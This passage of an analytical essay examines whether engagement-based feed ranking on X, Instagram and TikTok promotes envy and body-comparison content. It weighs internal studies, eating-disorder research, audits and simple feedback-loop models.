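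This depends on envious looks being easier to predict, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Deliberate habits can be very regular, like reading the same gardening column every Sunday. Envy may depend on facts the app doesn't have, such as whether the woman's own manager turned her down for a promotion that morning. Researchers could test this by asking people which of their looks they endorsed and which they regretted, then checking whether a ranking model had predicted the regretted ones more accurately.

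### What negative feedback and retention can correct

An engineer at X could object that real feeds do not rely on clicks alone. Their formulas subtract points for posts that people are likely to reject, and companies notice when users leave. Both are different kinds of data from clicks, so the identification problem does not rule out using them to tell envy from liking.

The negative weights are large. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists the August figures as −234 for a report, about −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that this particular person will take that action, so one report does not cancel hundreds of likes, contrary to what people claimed when the figures came out. But even a very small probability can matter. In the table of scores for the woman on the train, the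 promotion post led the pottery post by 0.03. A predicted chance of seven in 10,000 that she would tap "not interested" on the promotion post would erase that lead.

So the correction could be powerful if people used the button for posts that made them envious, but they might not. The woman *was* interested in her classmate's news, so the button's label is wrong for her. Muting him would hide news of his wedding as well as his promotions. People who deny feeling envy are also unlikely to search a menu for a way to report it. Nobody seems to have measured how often people reject posts that prompted a painful comparison, and without that rate a weight of −43 could be far too strong or far too weak.

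The weights have also changed since August. Mick, who reads each release of the code with an AI model's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" has gone from −43.2 to −55.72. He now puts the weight for a like at 0.708, so a tap on "not interested" counts about 79 times as much as a like, down from 86 times in August.

Mick describes another change that does more to address the problem. X now labels posts that push people to reply, and according to the company's description, the app ignores predicted replies when it ranks a post with that label. The public code is missing one switch, so he can't confirm that the rule is active. If it is, X has accepted that some engagement is poor evidence of interest because of how a post obtained it. Applying the same idea to envy would be harder, because a request for replies is visible in the post itself, while the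 same news of a promotion may hurt one reader and delight another.

Retention, meaning whether people still use the app months later, is better evidence in one respect, because someone who quits the app has usually judged it on more than one post. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company look at how many people use its app as well as how long they spend on it. Long sessions combined with a falling number of users would be a warning.

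In their model, however, retention gives a late warning. When moreishness on feed B rises from zero to 0.8, the value of a session to the user falls by two-thirds, from 6 to 2, but she keeps coming back because 2 is still better than nothing. Retention would show that the app is worth something to her, but not that a less moreish version would be worth three times as much. Meanwhile, the time people spend on the app, which Musk cited as a sign of progress, would have tripled.

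Retention is even weaker evidence that people like an app when they stay because everyone else does. Most of the TikTok users in the campus experiment would have paid to be rid of the app if the others lost it too, but they would still have counted as retained users in TikTok's figures.

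## Whether feeds show more comparison content to the people it troubles

If ranking by engagement promotes comparison content, people should see more of it in a ranked feed than in a feed with another order, such as newest first. The difference should be largest for people who find such posts hard to scroll past. Outsiders can rarely test this directly because the company controls the order. Most researchers have instead compared what different people saw, and nearly all the records cover posts about bodies rather than careers or money.

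### What Instagram counted in 2021

In 2021, Instagram's researchers measured how often people saw posts on topics linked to negative appearance comparison, which leaves people feeling worse about their looks. These posts made up 18 percent of views on Explore, 14 percent on Feed and 9 percent on Stories. Explore recommends posts mostly from accounts the person does not follow, Stories come from accounts they do follow, and Feed mixes the two. So people seem to see more comparison content where the ranking model has more posts to choose from. The company's researchers had already warned in March 2020 that Explore could send people deep into harmful content.

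However, the 2021 figures for topics that rarely prompt such comparison follow the same pattern.

| | Explore | Feed | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-comparison topics | 18% | 14% | 9% |
| Low-comparison topics | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| All other views | 71% | 76% | 85% |
| High-comparison share of the two groups | 62% | 58% | 60% |

People saw twice as much high-comparison content on Explore as on Stories, but they also saw nearly twice as much low-comparison content. This may be because posts on Explore are easier to sort by topic. A polished workout video clearly belongs under fitness, but a friend's blurry story about her lunch may not fit any topic. Among posts classified as either high- or low-comparison, the high-comparison share hardly varied and was slightly lower on Feed than on Stories.

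These figures do not rule out a problem with Explore, because they are averages over all users and could hide a large difference among the people whose attention such posts hold. They do show that the gap between 18 and 9 percent is weak evidence that ranking favours comparison in particular.

Reuters (2021) reported on another internal study, in which people who saw more celebrity content in their Instagram feeds also made more negative comparisons. Celebrities produced almost half of what people saw. But people choose to follow celebrities, so their feeds might be full of them however the posts were ranked.

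### The study of 1,149 teenagers

Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story about an internal document, describes a later Meta study that compared teenagers who were troubled by what they saw with teenagers who were not. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers in the United States whether, and how often, they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 223 of them, about a fifth, often did. The researchers then sampled about 500 items from what each group had seen over three months and labelled them by hand.

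The researchers looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content, which included posts that prominently showed the chest, buttocks or thighs, posts that judged body types, and posts about disordered eating or negative body image. Such posts made up 10.5 percent of what the 223 teenagers saw and 3.3 percent of what the others saw.

With samples of 500, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If each item was drawn independently, the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to five. The first group's sample also averages only about two items per teenager, so it cannot show whether most of them saw somewhat more of this content or a few saw a great deal.

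The bigger problem is working out how much of the difference came from ranking. Suppose comparison content would make up a share $b$ of what a person saw with the newest posts first, and ranking multiplies that share by $m$. She then sees a share $mb$. With 1 for the teenagers who often felt bad and 2 for the others, the study found that

$$\frac{m_1 b_1}{m_2 b_2} = \frac{10.5}{3.3} \approx 3.2$$

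If the two groups had the same $b$, ranking produced the whole difference. If they had the same $m$, the first group saw 3.2 times as much only because of the accounts they followed. Or the first group's $b$ and $m$ could each have been about 1.8 times as high. The study measured only the product of $b$ and $m$, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers acknowledged that they could not establish the direction of cause, and that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking the material out. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, took the study as support for the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from searches, which is a good reason to doubt that the teenagers searched for the material.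 But they could also have influenced their feeds by following the accounts or by stopping whenever such a post appeared. If a girl stops on a picture of someone's thighs and Instagram shows her ten more, her behaviour and the ranking have both contributed. Whether she was seeking those pictures depends on whether she would endorse having stopped, and the study did not establish that.

Another difficulty is that the survey asked teenagers how they felt after using Instagram, so anyone who happened to see a lot of these posts was more likely to end up in the troubled group. A girl whose older cousin models swimwear might see such posts every day and feel worse for it, even if her feed were in chronological order.

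The troubled teenagers also saw more of other upsetting material. Content that Meta classes under headings such as "risky behavior", "harm & cruelty" and "suffering" made up 27 percent of what they saw, against 13.6 percent for the others. Because some of this material, such as fight videos, doesn't usually make people compare their bodies with anyone's, part of the difference may come from something broader than comparison, such as low mood drawing teenagers to grim posts of every kind.

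### What TikTok delivered and what people liked

TikTok is better for studying the effect of ranking, because its main page, For You, depends much less on whom people follow, and new users can start watching without following anyone. If the system knew nothing about its users, it would presumably show most of them much the same videos, so $b$ should be similar for everyone. If two people's For You pages differ greatly, most of the difference must therefore have come through the recommendation system.

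*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, with those of 49 healthy people. Participants downloaded their TikTok records for the researchers, who analysed 1.03 million videos delivered over one month and identified four kinds relevant to eating disorders. The group with eating disorders received more of each kind, and Psychology Perspective's *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the figures.

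| Kind of video | Increase over healthy users | Times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | 335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | 142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating disorder videos | 4,343% | 44 |

An increase of 4,343 percent means about 44 times as many of these videos, but Michigan State University (2026) told readers that people with eating disorders receive over 4,000 times more. Even 44 times as many may not be a large part of a feed. If healthy users received one such video in every 10,000, users with eating disorders would receive 44, or less than half a percent.

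The researchers also looked at which videos people liked. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a later review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), says that people with eating disorders were "slightly" more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but "much" more likely to receive them. It suggests that the system was responding mainly to passive signals such as watch time. The third claim would predict this if these users were staring at videos they did not want to approve of. Michigan State University overstates the finding by saying that people receive these videos whether or not they engage with them "in any way". The researchers compared the videos people received with the ones they liked, and someone who never likes a dieting video may still watch it to the end.

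Watch time is an inferred explanation for the gap, and there are others. A person with anorexia might search for diet videos but avoid liking them, because a friend could find out or because she knows a like will bring more of them. Searches and saved videos also affect what TikTok recommends.

Ranking can also turn a small difference in interest into a large difference in what people see. Suppose a model scores cooking videos at 0.30 for two users, and dieting videos at 0.29 for the first and 0.31 for the second. If it always shows the higher-scoring kind, the first user gets only cooking and the second only dieting, although their scores for dieting differ by only 7 percent. Real feeds mix in some variety, so the result would be less extreme. Even a system that learned only from likes, and so did not count staring as liking, could in principle produce a pattern like the one Griffiths and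 his colleagues found, because ranking would still exaggerate slight preferences.

Time spent on TikTok does not explain the difference. Griffiths and colleagues report that the two groups' records showed statistically identical use, even though people with eating disorders said they found it much harder to stop. People with eating disorders also reported comparing their appearance with others' on TikTok far more often, a large difference of 0.86 standard deviations. These self-reports link the people who received these videos with comparison, which the video counts alone could not do.

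People with more severe symptoms had feeds that leaned more heavily towards these videos. The symptoms could have shaped the feeds, the feeds could have worsened the symptoms, or both. The researchers could not tell which came first because they saw only one month of feeds that TikTok had already personalised. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of 58 studies by Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026), suggests collecting the same records from new users to see how the system responds to them from the start.

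*Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) is a survey whose results are consistent with the same chain of events. People who engaged more with appearance and eating videos were also recommended more of them, and the recommendations were linked to more upward comparison and more symptoms. But these results are also correlational, so they can't show that engagement came first.

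### People who say they did not want it

Some people report being shown this content while trying to avoid it, which counts against the idea that they sought it out. In Loughborough University's *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content*, people recovering from eating disorders described blocking triggering material and following recovery accounts, but many felt that the apps kept recommending weight-loss, fitness and appearance posts. The young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* described watching a single video on TikTok and then getting more and more like it. The researchers called another theme "Morbid Curiosity", which is a good name for viewing that people may not endorse.

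These people were reporting from memory and could not know why the app had shown them a video. They may also have remembered a diet video that upset them and forgotten many videos on other subjects. Still, if an app keeps recommending posts like the ones someone has blocked, its owner cannot defend this by saying that the person wanted them.

Looking for help may itself lead a feed to show harmful posts. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined one month of TikTok records from 42 people with eating disorders, apparently the same group as before. The researchers used hashtags, including misspellings meant to get past TikTok's filters, to sort videos into recovery content and content that encourages eating disorders. People who received more of one kind also received more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for the total number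 of videos each person received.

We would expect this result from a model that detects an interest in eating disorders but cannot distinguish wanting to recover from wanting to lose more weight. Another possible explanation is that some people searched for both kinds of video. The two kinds are also hard for anyone to tell apart. In a sample of 250 posts with recovery hashtags, half contained elements that encourage eating disorders, such as comparisons of weight. About a quarter of the videos identified in the 42 people's feeds had hashtags of both kinds, and the main analysis left those out.

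### Audits with test accounts

Researchers can use test accounts to find out how an app responds to behaviour they have chosen themselves, without a real user's insecurities or interests affecting the result. The best version of this test would use pairs of accounts with the same age, sex and location. One would stay on every post about bodies for twenty seconds, and the other would scroll past. If the app then recommended more such posts to the first account than to the second, the extra viewing time would have caused the difference.

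Most published audits are simpler. *Dangerous by Design*, a report by the campaign group Tech Transparency Project, describes an Instagram account that the group registered to a 14-year-old. Instagram recommended several large "thinfluencer" accounts, which post polished pictures promoting dangerous thinness, and smaller private accounts of young people focused on extreme weight loss. Another of the group's test accounts gained more than seven times its original audience in the three weeks after its last activity. The group took this as a sign that Instagram had been recommending the account to other people.

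A more recent audit tested Instagram after Meta had promised to keep posts about self-harm and eating disorders away from teenagers. According to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, the app still recommended body image content, self-harm content and violent videos to the researchers' teenage test accounts.

These audits are good evidence of what Instagram would recommend to a teenager, but much weaker evidence of how often it did so, because a campaign group has reason to report the worst of what it finds. Without a matched account that behaved differently, they also cannot show that engagement caused the recommendations. Paired accounts could show that spending longer on posts about bodies brings more of them, but not that unhappy teenagers spend longer on them, because the researcher decides how long each account spends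 on a post.

### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

The most direct test is to turn off ranking for randomly chosen people. Meta and a group of academics did this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, in the same project as the deactivation trial. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that people who got the newest posts first for three months spent much less time on both apps. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

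That experiment shows that ranking increased engagement. The researchers were studying politics, so they didn't measure how much of the increase came from comparison. The experiment also shows that ranking can reduce some unwelcome content. People with chronological feeds saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both apps, though they saw less uncivil content on Facebook.

Comparison content could also increase or decrease in a chronological feed. There might be fewer photos of strangers with perfect stomachs, but if friends' posts took their place, there might be more news from former classmates and colleagues. The woman on the train would still see her classmate's promotion if she opened the app soon after he posted it.

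In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person with the newest posts from accounts that person followed. They report that the ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents. People said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. This fits the third claim's pattern, with political hostility in place of envy. The same method would work for comparison if researchers asked people whether each post had made them measure themselves against someone and whether they were glad to have seen it.

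People would not necessarily choose a chronological feed. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, says he switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. He is only one user, and he mostly sees posts about aeroplanes, but many people may share his reaction. A feed can show someone too much comparison content and still be better overall than the same posts in chronological order.

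### What the companies say, and what they have changed

After the press reported on Instagram's research in 2021, the company objected to how journalists had read it. Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) said that on 11 of 12 problems, teenage girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than to say it made it worse. The exception was body image. This is a fair answer to the claim that Instagram harms girls in every way, but it does little to defend the company on social comparison. It also isn't evidence about ranking, because the girls were judging Instagram as a whole.

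In *Using research to improve your experience*, Instagram also described plans to suggest other topics to people who looked repeatedly at content that might contribute to negative comparison. The plan would treat repeated looking as a possible sign of trouble, at least for some topics, which largely concedes that what people look at doesn't reliably show what they want. It would still annoy people who have good reasons to look, such as a physiotherapist who watches exercise videos for work.

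Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the later study of teenagers showed that the company was committed to understanding and improving its products. He pointed to plans to show teenagers content in line with PG-13 film standards, and said that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram. Neither measure directly targets the posts in the study, because those posts did not break Instagram's rules and PG-13 films often show slim people in swimwear.

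Meta would also have trouble finding the posts. Deccan Chronicle reports that the company's existing tools missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive content that the researchers thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers were not especially surprised, because the tools were built to catch rule-breaking and Meta had only recently started work on one for this kind of content. Until such a tool works, the filters will catch few of these posts, even when a model has learned to show them to a particular teenager.

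TikTok blocks or limits videos that promote eating disorders, although people get around this by misspelling hashtags. It also lets users press "not interested" or reset their For You page. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that patients try these controls, but warn that nobody has tested whether they work and that the old pattern may return.

Kentucky's attorney general has separately accused TikTok of changing its algorithm to show fewer people it considered unattractive. NPR reported the allegation in 2024, from unredacted parts of the state's lawsuit. TikTok said the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context. If the allegation is true, TikTok showed everyone more people to compare themselves with. But staff would have made this change, so it would not show that a model had learned from engagement to promote comparison.

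### Which evidence best isolates ranking

The table puts the evidence in order, starting with the design that best separates the ranking model's contribution from everything else.

| Evidence | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked and chronological feeds | Different orders for similar people, or for the same person | The experiments studied politics, not comparison |
| Test accounts | The app's response to behaviour that researchers chose | Usually no matched account, and no real person's behaviour |
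| TikTok records | Videos delivered and videos liked, with and without eating disorders | Likes miss searching and watching |
| Instagram's 2021 counts | Explore, Feed and Stories | Low-comparison topics show nearly the same pattern |
| Meta's study of teenagers | Teenagers who often felt bad and those who did not | Cannot separate ranking from seeking, or cause from effect |

The study of teenagers comes last because it compared people rather than rankings, and chose them by how Instagram made them feel. It is still the best evidence that troubled teenagers on Instagram see more of this content, which matters to a parent whatever the cause. The TikTok records also suggest a cause, since it is hard to see how the feeds could have become so different unless the recommendation system had responded to something those users did. But there is no evidence that the users would have disowned that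 behavior.

Meta could fill most of this gap by repeating its 2020 experiment with different questions. It would ask people how often they compare themselves with others, then randomly give half of them a chronological feed and count the comparison content each person sees. If the third claim is right, ranking should increase that content, and increase it most for people who compare themselves often. Meta would also need to show participants some posts they had stopped on and ask whether they were glad to have seen them.

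## How a feed produces the behaviour it then learns from

The woman on the train can stop only on posts the app shows her. If she stopped on ten posts about other people's careers last month and forty this month, she may have become more interested in careers, or the app may have shown her four times as many of those posts. The fourth claim is that promoting comparison content produces more of the behaviour that led the app to promote it. Meta's study of teenagers could not test this because it did not compare the same people before and after a change.

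Three feedback loops could make the claim true.

- The selection loop needs no change in anyone's tastes. The app shows more of whatever got the most engagement, and people engage with it more because they see more of it.
- In the viewer loop, the posts change the person who sees them. They may alter her reference group, lower her mood or give her more to check, so that she stops more often on posts of the same kind.
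- In the creator loop, people who post notice what gets attention and make more of it, which gives the app more comparison content to choose from.

A company could end the selection loop by changing how it ranks posts, because that loop doesn't change users' tastes. After a viewer loop, a user might keep stopping at comparison posts for some time. After a creator loop, even an unranked feed would contain more comparison posts than before.

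### Five rounds in an invented feed

Suppose comparison posts make up 20 percent of someone's feed. They hold her attention 40 percent of the time and other posts do so 25 percent of the time, the same rates as for the house and the bookbinding. After each round, the app gives each kind of post a share of the feed equal to its share of her looks. If $s_t$ is the comparison posts' share in round $t$ and $h_t$ is the probability that one holds her attention, then

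$$s_{t+1} = \frac{s_t h_t}{s_t h_t + 0.25\,(1 - s_t)}$$

Suppose a feed starts with 100 posts, 20 of them comparison posts. The user gives those 20 posts 8 looks and the other 80 posts 20 looks. Comparison posts got 8 of the 28 looks, so the feed raises their share to 29 percent. In the next round they get even more looks because there are more of them. After five rounds they make up 72 percent of the feed, although the user is no keener on them than at the start.

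Now add a viewer loop. Suppose that seeing more comparison posts makes her more likely to stop on each one, by 0.2 times the increase in their share since the start:

$$h_t = 0.40 + 0.2\,(s_t - 0.20)$$

| Round | Share if her tastes stay fixed | Share if her tastes change | Chance that she stops, if her tastes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 39% | 40% | 0.44 |
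| 3 | 51% | 54% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 62% | 69% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 72% | 81% | 0.52 |

The ranking caused the entire increase in comparison posts, from 20 to 81 percent of what she sees. Most of that increase would have happened even if her interest in them had stayed the same. Her chance of stopping at one was already 0.40, and the feed raised it to 0.52, which accounts for the last 9 percentage points of the increase.

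The app's records could easily exaggerate the change. She goes from looking at 8 comparison posts in every 100 posts to about 43, as though she had become five times as interested. Dividing those looks by the number of comparison posts she saw gives a true increase of about 31 percent. Even then, the records would not show whether the feed caused the increase or she had started looking for a new job.

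A new test would not reveal the problem to the company either. If it showed her equal numbers of both kinds of post, it would find that comparison posts now hold her attention about twice as often as the others, up from 1.6 times at the start. That would seem to confirm that the ranking had been correct.

The number 0.2 is invented, and the viewer loop depends on it. If it were zero, there would be no loop, and if it were negative, she would tire of comparison posts as she saw more of them. To estimate the real value, a company could show randomly chosen users more comparison content for a month, then show everyone the same posts and count how often each group stops on them.

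The selection loop compounds under this rule because the app counts how often she looks at each kind of post without adjusting for how many of that kind she saw. If the app went back to the original mix each time and weighted it by how often she stops on each kind, comparison posts would rise to 29 percent and stay there, or to 30 percent if her tastes changed. Real ranking models predict what will happen each time a post is shown, so they do not follow either rule exactly. A model that always put the post with the highest prediction first would fill the feed with comparison posts in a single round, unless other rules kept some variety.

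### Boredom, exploration and quitting

People tire of seeing the same kind of post. Suppose her chance of stopping to look at a comparison post falls by 0.5 times the increase in those posts' share of the feed. Comparison posts then make up 48 percent of the feed after five rounds, instead of 72 percent. They level off at 50 percent, where they hold her attention no more often than other posts, so the app stops adding more.

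An app can also explore, which means showing posts other than those its model predicts will do best, to learn about them. If the app in the fixed-taste example reserved a fifth of the feed for posts in the original mix, comparison posts would reach 49 percent after five rounds and level off at about 62 percent. The effect is larger than a fifth because the reserved posts also change the data the app learns from in the next round.

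When users quit an app, their departure can strengthen the loop for those who remain. Suppose 40 of an app's 100 users find comparison posts painful and pause on 30 percent of them, while the other 60 enjoy them and pause on 50 percent. The average is 42 percent. If the 40 leave, it rises to 50 percent, and a model that learns from all users together now has stronger evidence for promoting comparison posts, because its data no longer includes the people who could have corrected it.

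### Training on data that the recommender shaped

Researchers studied the selection loop in simulations well before the current argument about envy. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) modelled communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item based on how much she expected to like it and how high it ranked in her recommendations. Second place in the list carried 57 percent as much weight as first place.

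The researchers trained some recommenders once and retrained others after every round on the items users had just picked. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had picked by the number at least one of them had picked. Two people who each picked ten items, five of them the same, would score 5 out of 15, or a third.

After the recommender was trained once, users became slightly more alike for a while. When it was retrained repeatedly, they became more alike than they would have been using a recommender with perfect information about their tastes, and this did not make them better off. The users who gained least also tended to become most like the person the system rated as most similar to them.

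So a recommender can pull behaviour away from taste without changing taste. For comparison content, this suggests that a feed could lead someone to read promotion news she does not care for because she resembles its keen readers in most other ways. However, the simulated users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, and none acted on impulse, so the simulation doesn't cover cases where people look at something and regret it.

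The MusicLab experiment found a selection loop among real people. As Lerman describes it, participants evaluated songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Early success made a song more visible, which brought it more success. Quality was a poor predictor of a song's popularity, which varied widely between identical versions of the site. Early luck could therefore decide whether an app learns to show someone kitchens or bookbinding.

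Later theoretical work allows for changing tastes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses an algorithm that recommends something, observes the response and adjusts. The algorithm is designed for users with fixed tastes, but in the paper's model users gradually come to prefer what it recommends. Under some conditions it still learns what they like. But if it relies heavily on recommendations that have already worked and rarely tries anything else, it can push users' tastes apart.

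Narrower recommendations can still be good ones. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which film recommendations became narrower over time, but the people who followed them had a positive experience. These models also rest on the assumption that seeing something makes people like it more. But envy might make someone look at a post more often without making them like it more, and they might even like it less.

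### A campaign to send people to bed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The app randomly chose a tenth of its users and ranked these videos slightly higher for them between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped the boost for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

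The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher among users with the boost than among the others, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. The difference in total use disappeared after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

These figures understate the effect on people who saw a reminder, because only 18 percent of users with the boost saw one, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the boost worked only through the reminders, it raised late-night use by 93 percent among people who saw one because of the boost. That is a very large effect for one video of about thirty seconds, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

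Luo and colleagues explain the result as forced exploration. They suggest that before the campaign, the app underestimated how much some people liked celebrity content, so it showed them little of it and had few chances to correct the estimate. When the boost showed these people a celebrity, they responded, and the app learned to show them more videos of related kinds.

The pattern of recommendations supports this. The categories that gained most were generally those celebrity fans had already been seeing a lot of. People also became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended, but that increase did not follow the same pattern. If the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content, people's own interest should have grown most in the related categories.

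Other results support the explanation less clearly. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only 1.5 percent above its usual level during the campaign, while games rose 3.9 percent and anime 2.2 percent. People who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content seemed to change most, as the explanation predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers also could not rule out that the videos made people fonder of the app in general. They doubt this because the same people did not watch more live streams, which the video ranking does not control.

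The campaign did not concern social comparison. Videos about people's looks gained a larger share of recommendations and fashion videos lost some of theirs, both by less than 2 percent of their usual level. The experiment is relevant here because it chose at random who got the boost, so people's earlier behaviour cannot explain why their feeds and habits differed afterwards. Research on comparison content includes no equivalent experiment.

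If the researchers' explanation is right, this was a selection loop, in which the app found a taste that people already had. The case also shows that exploration does not always restrain the feed, because here it gave the app the evidence it needed to keep people up. Nobody asked those people whether they were glad to have stayed, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether the change was good for them.

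### When the feed becomes the reference group

A feed could make someone more responsive to comparison by changing the people she compares herself with. Even without ranking, people tend to see peers who are better connected than they are, because people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do (the friendship paradox).

In a hypothetical group of five classmates, Maya is friends with all the others, Tom and Priya are also friends with each other, and Leo and Zoe are friends only with Maya. Each person posts twice, and people with more friends get more likes. Maya gets 10 likes on one post and 30 on the other, Tom and Priya each get 5 and 15, and Leo and Zoe each get 2 and 8.

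| Person | Friends | Average number of friends their friends have | Likes per post of their own | Likes per post they see, with every post shown | Likes per post they see, with only the most-liked half shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 4 | 1.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Tom | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Priya | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Leo | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Zoe | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
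| Average | 2 | 3.1 | 10 | 15.5 | 23.3 |

The average person in the class has 2 friends, but those friends have 3.1 on average. Maya causes the difference because she is friends with four people, while Leo is friends with only one. Her posts also reach four people, so the average person sees posts with more likes than their own. If the feed shows only the most-liked half of posts, the gap widens from 5.5 likes to 13.3, although nobody has become more popular.

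The friendship paradox follows from arithmetic whenever any two friends have different numbers of friends. The like paradox also requires that well-connected people get more likes per post, which is plausible but not certain. Apps do not rank by likes alone, but predicted likes raise a post's score on X, so X's ranking should add to the effect.

The arithmetic shows what Zoe sees, but not what she concludes from it. She may know that Maya is unusual. *Envy on Facebook* (Krasnova, Wenninger and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey by Chou and Edge in which more active Facebook users agreed more strongly that others had better lives than they did. People may get that impression from the site, or people who already believe it may use the site more.

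Even if the feed lowers Zoe's opinion of her own standing, she might study Maya's posts more closely or start scrolling past them. In the five-round example, studying them more closely would make the invented number positive, and scrolling past them would make it negative.

### Mood and envy

Low mood might also lead people to look at more of what lowered it. Kelly and Sharot (2024) tested this in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*. They asked 102 people to read two web pages, drawn at random from six with very negative text for some people and from six neutral ones for the others. People who read the negative pages reported a worse mood afterwards (β = −0.50). Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages chose pages with more negative text than the others did, by 0.44 standard deviations.

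The researchers conclude that mood and browsing affect each other. The experiment is good evidence that reading one kind of page can lead people to choose more pages like it, though mood may not be the reason. Someone who has just read about a murder may look up the trial out of curiosity, however she feels. The experiment also followed people through only one cycle, so it can't show whether the effect grows or fades.

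Participants in Kelly and Sharot's experiment chose their own pages instead of seeing a ranked feed, and Kelly and Sharot only speculate that algorithms trained on past behaviour could make the loop worse. The researchers also scored pages by how positive or negative the words were, so a cheerful post announcing a promotion would count as positive even if it hurt a former classmate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether seeing such posts leads people to look at more of them.

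The Facebook study by Scherr and colleagues, described earlier, deals more directly with social comparison, but it supports only the half of the loop in which low mood leads to envy and checking.

Envy could complete a loop even if it had no lasting effect on mood. Krasnova and colleagues cite experiments by Hill and colleagues in which people studied information about others more attentively when envy was involved. If a feed with more comparison posts makes people more envious, and envy makes them look more closely, their dwell time should rise.

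The evidence that exposure makes people more envious is weaker. Krasnova and colleagues surveyed 227 people, mostly students in Germany. Those who more often browsed their news feed, friends' conversations and other people's profiles reported more envy (a coefficient of 0.37), and more envious people were less satisfied with their lives (−0.37). The researchers treat browsing as the cause of the envy, but results from a survey taken at one time fit envy causing browsing equally well, since envious people have a reason to look at profiles.

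Kelly and Sharot also found a possible way to interrupt such a loop. In another experiment, 109 people chose between search results, and about half of them saw labels showing whether each page tended to make people feel better or worse. Those who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Some people may keep choosing content that lowers their mood partly because they can't tell in advance how it will make them feel.

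### Envy, self-promotion and what creators post

Envious people may respond by showing off. Krasnova and colleagues suggest that this could produce a "self-promotion – envy spiral", in which one person's boastful post makes others envious, they post boasts of their own, and those posts make still more people envious. The woman on the train might go home and post about a prize she won last year, and another former classmate would then read about two successes.

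The researchers' evidence suggests that what people post shapes what others envy. In an earlier survey of 357 people, also mostly students in Germany, 21 percent of those who described their latest experience of envy said it had happened on Facebook. Travel and leisure accounted for 56 percent of these cases and 19 percent of those offline. Success at work accounted for 3 percent on Facebook and 16 percent offline. The researchers think people post so many holiday photographs because these let them show off without seeming to, whereas a picture of an expensive watch looks like bragging.

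Neither survey tested the spiral itself, because neither followed people to see whether envy changed what they posted. Later surveys have linked envy with more self-promotion, but people who care a great deal about status may be more prone to both. Benign envy may also lead someone to spend the evening on a job application instead of posting. To find a spiral, researchers would need to know whose posts each person saw and what the viewer posted in the following days.

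Creators can also respond to attention without envying anyone. Suppose comparison posts make up 20 percent of the posts available in the five-round example but fill 72 percent of the feed by the end. Each comparison post then appears about 10 times as often as any other post and is 1.6 times as likely to hold attention when it appears, so it holds attention about 17 times as often overall. Someone who posts about both her bookbinding and her kitchen would soon notice the difference.

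Creators on the Chinese app in the sleep campaign can also sell products through their videos, so more viewers can mean more sales. But as more creators switch to kitchen videos, they compete for the same space and each gains less.

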